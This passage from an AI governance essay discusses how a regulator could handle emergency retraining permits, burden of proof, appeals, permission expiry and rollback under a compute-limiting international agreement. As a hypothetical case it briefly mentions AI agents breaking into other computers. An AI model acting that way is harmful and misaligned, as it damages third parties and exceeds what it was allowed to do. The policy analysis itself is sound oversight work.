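Developers can often contain a fault without training, by restoring an older version or blocking some requests. Sometimes they need new weights within days, for example when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the model's safeguards. The regulator could then let a developer skip the five-day wait if the fix follows an accepted plan and takes less than 10^21 FLOP. The developer would notify the regulator before starting and file a hash of the new weights before release. The regulator would complete the no-gain test within 14 days and order the developer to withdraw the new weights if they failed.

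The MIRI draft normally requires countries to get approval before moving AI chips, but in an emergency they can move them first and notify the technical body as soon as practicable. The body then checks that the move took place as reported. A rule for urgent retraining could work the same way, though it is harder for inspectors to measure capability after a training run than to count chips after a move.

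For training, the draft's only emergency power applies to general limits, not individual models. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change these limits for 30 days without the executive council's approval. The power covers the FLOP limits, the size of clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.

Suppose a company urgently needs 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to stop its agents from breaking into other computers. The head of the technical body could raise the approval threshold to 2 × 10^22, but every other developer could then use the higher threshold for a month. The models those developers trained would still exist after the change lapsed. An emergency permit for a single model would avoid this.

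Companies might call too many fixes emergencies. The regulator could count emergency runs against the annual allowance and withdraw the emergency privilege from a company whose claimed emergencies repeatedly turn out to be routine.

### Burden of proof and appeals

Which side loses when the evidence is unclear can depend on the track. Under presumed approval, the request is approved unless the regulator objects in time and gives reasons. Under full review, the developer must show why the run is necessary and how it will detect a gain, and the request is refused if the regulator does not respond. On every track, the developer must rule out a gain above the margin before release.

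Scher and colleagues put a heavier burden on anyone who breaks the training limits by defining unauthorised AI development beyond those limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A company that used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP without authorisation to teach an older model to refuse dangerous requests would be presumed to be making such an attempt, whatever its purpose. This spares inspectors an argument about intentions, but it makes a good advance ruling very valuable to companies.

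The draft partly provides for such rulings by letting researchers and organisations ask the technical body whether a project counts as restricted research. The FDA similarly encourages companies to discuss a change plan before submitting it. An AI regulator could publish its answers without the technical details, so that similar requests get similar treatment.

Appeals are a bigger gap. The draft's dispute article is for countries, which must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give a clarification within five days. If an American inspector refused a French company's security fix, France could complain to the United States and then to the executive council. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States could block a remedy.

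A panel of technical experts who took no part in the original decision could hear the company's appeal within, say, ten days. Training would have to wait for the panel's decision, unless the request qualified as an emergency. Other governments should be able to appeal against an approval, because a company has no reason to challenge one it shouldn't have received.

### Expiry and rollback

Permissions should expire because training methods improve. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, 8 × 10^21 FLOP would achieve six months after the regulator gave permission what took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP at the time. A moratorium that also restricted research should slow these gains, but the regulator couldn't count on it.

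*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at expiry dates for whole agreements. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the restrictions end whether or not the risk has changed, and developers who expect this can prepare for it. An expiry date on a single permission may instead lead a developer to rush to use it. The regulator can reduce this pressure by renewing permissions quickly when neither the plan nor the available methods have changed.

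Every permission should also name the version the developer will return to if something goes wrong. The developer keeps that version ready to run and tests switching back to it beforehand. If the new version fixed a serious fault, however, switching back would reintroduce that fault. The regulator might then leave the new version in service with limits on its use, or have the developer withdraw the model until a better fix is ready.

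None of this works for weights that people can download, since a developer can't recall the copies. Every retrained open model should therefore go through full review, even if the only change is a refusal fine-tune. That would considerably burden small developers and universities, which rely on open models most.

### The cost of each mistake

When a regulator blocks a fix that adds no capability, it mostly harms the model's users and the other people the model can harm. For example, blocking an update to GPT-5 would have left people in a mental health crisis with worse replies. The developer also loses customers and may have to withdraw the model. Those affected can complain, and the regulator can reverse its decision, but a reversal doesn't undo the harm already done.

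When a regulator mistakenly allows a capability gain, the risk falls on everyone, including people in countries that had no part in the decision. The developer and its customers may benefit at first. It may take months for anyone to notice the mistake, and by then someone may have stolen the weights or used the model for forbidden research. A regulator that hears mainly from frustrated companies and users could easily become too lenient.

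Adding questions to a test can reduce the number of harmless updates it rejects without making it more likely to approve updates that add too much capability. Suppose 100 safety updates a year add no capability. With 2,600 paired questions and a margin of 2 points, about 10 of them would be rejected on the first attempt. With 5,000 questions, fewer than one would. An update whose true gain was exactly 2 points would be no more likely to pass the longer test. This assumes that the questions are unrelated and the tests are fair, but the extra questions would be a very small burden compared with delaying about nine useful fixes a year.

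Before training, the regulator has only a plan to review, so no test can settle the decision. It should then consider what else the developer could do. Refusing the knowledge update does little harm if a database can supply the same facts. But if the regulator refuses to let a company train its agents to stop breaking into other computers, the company might have no remedy except to switch them off.
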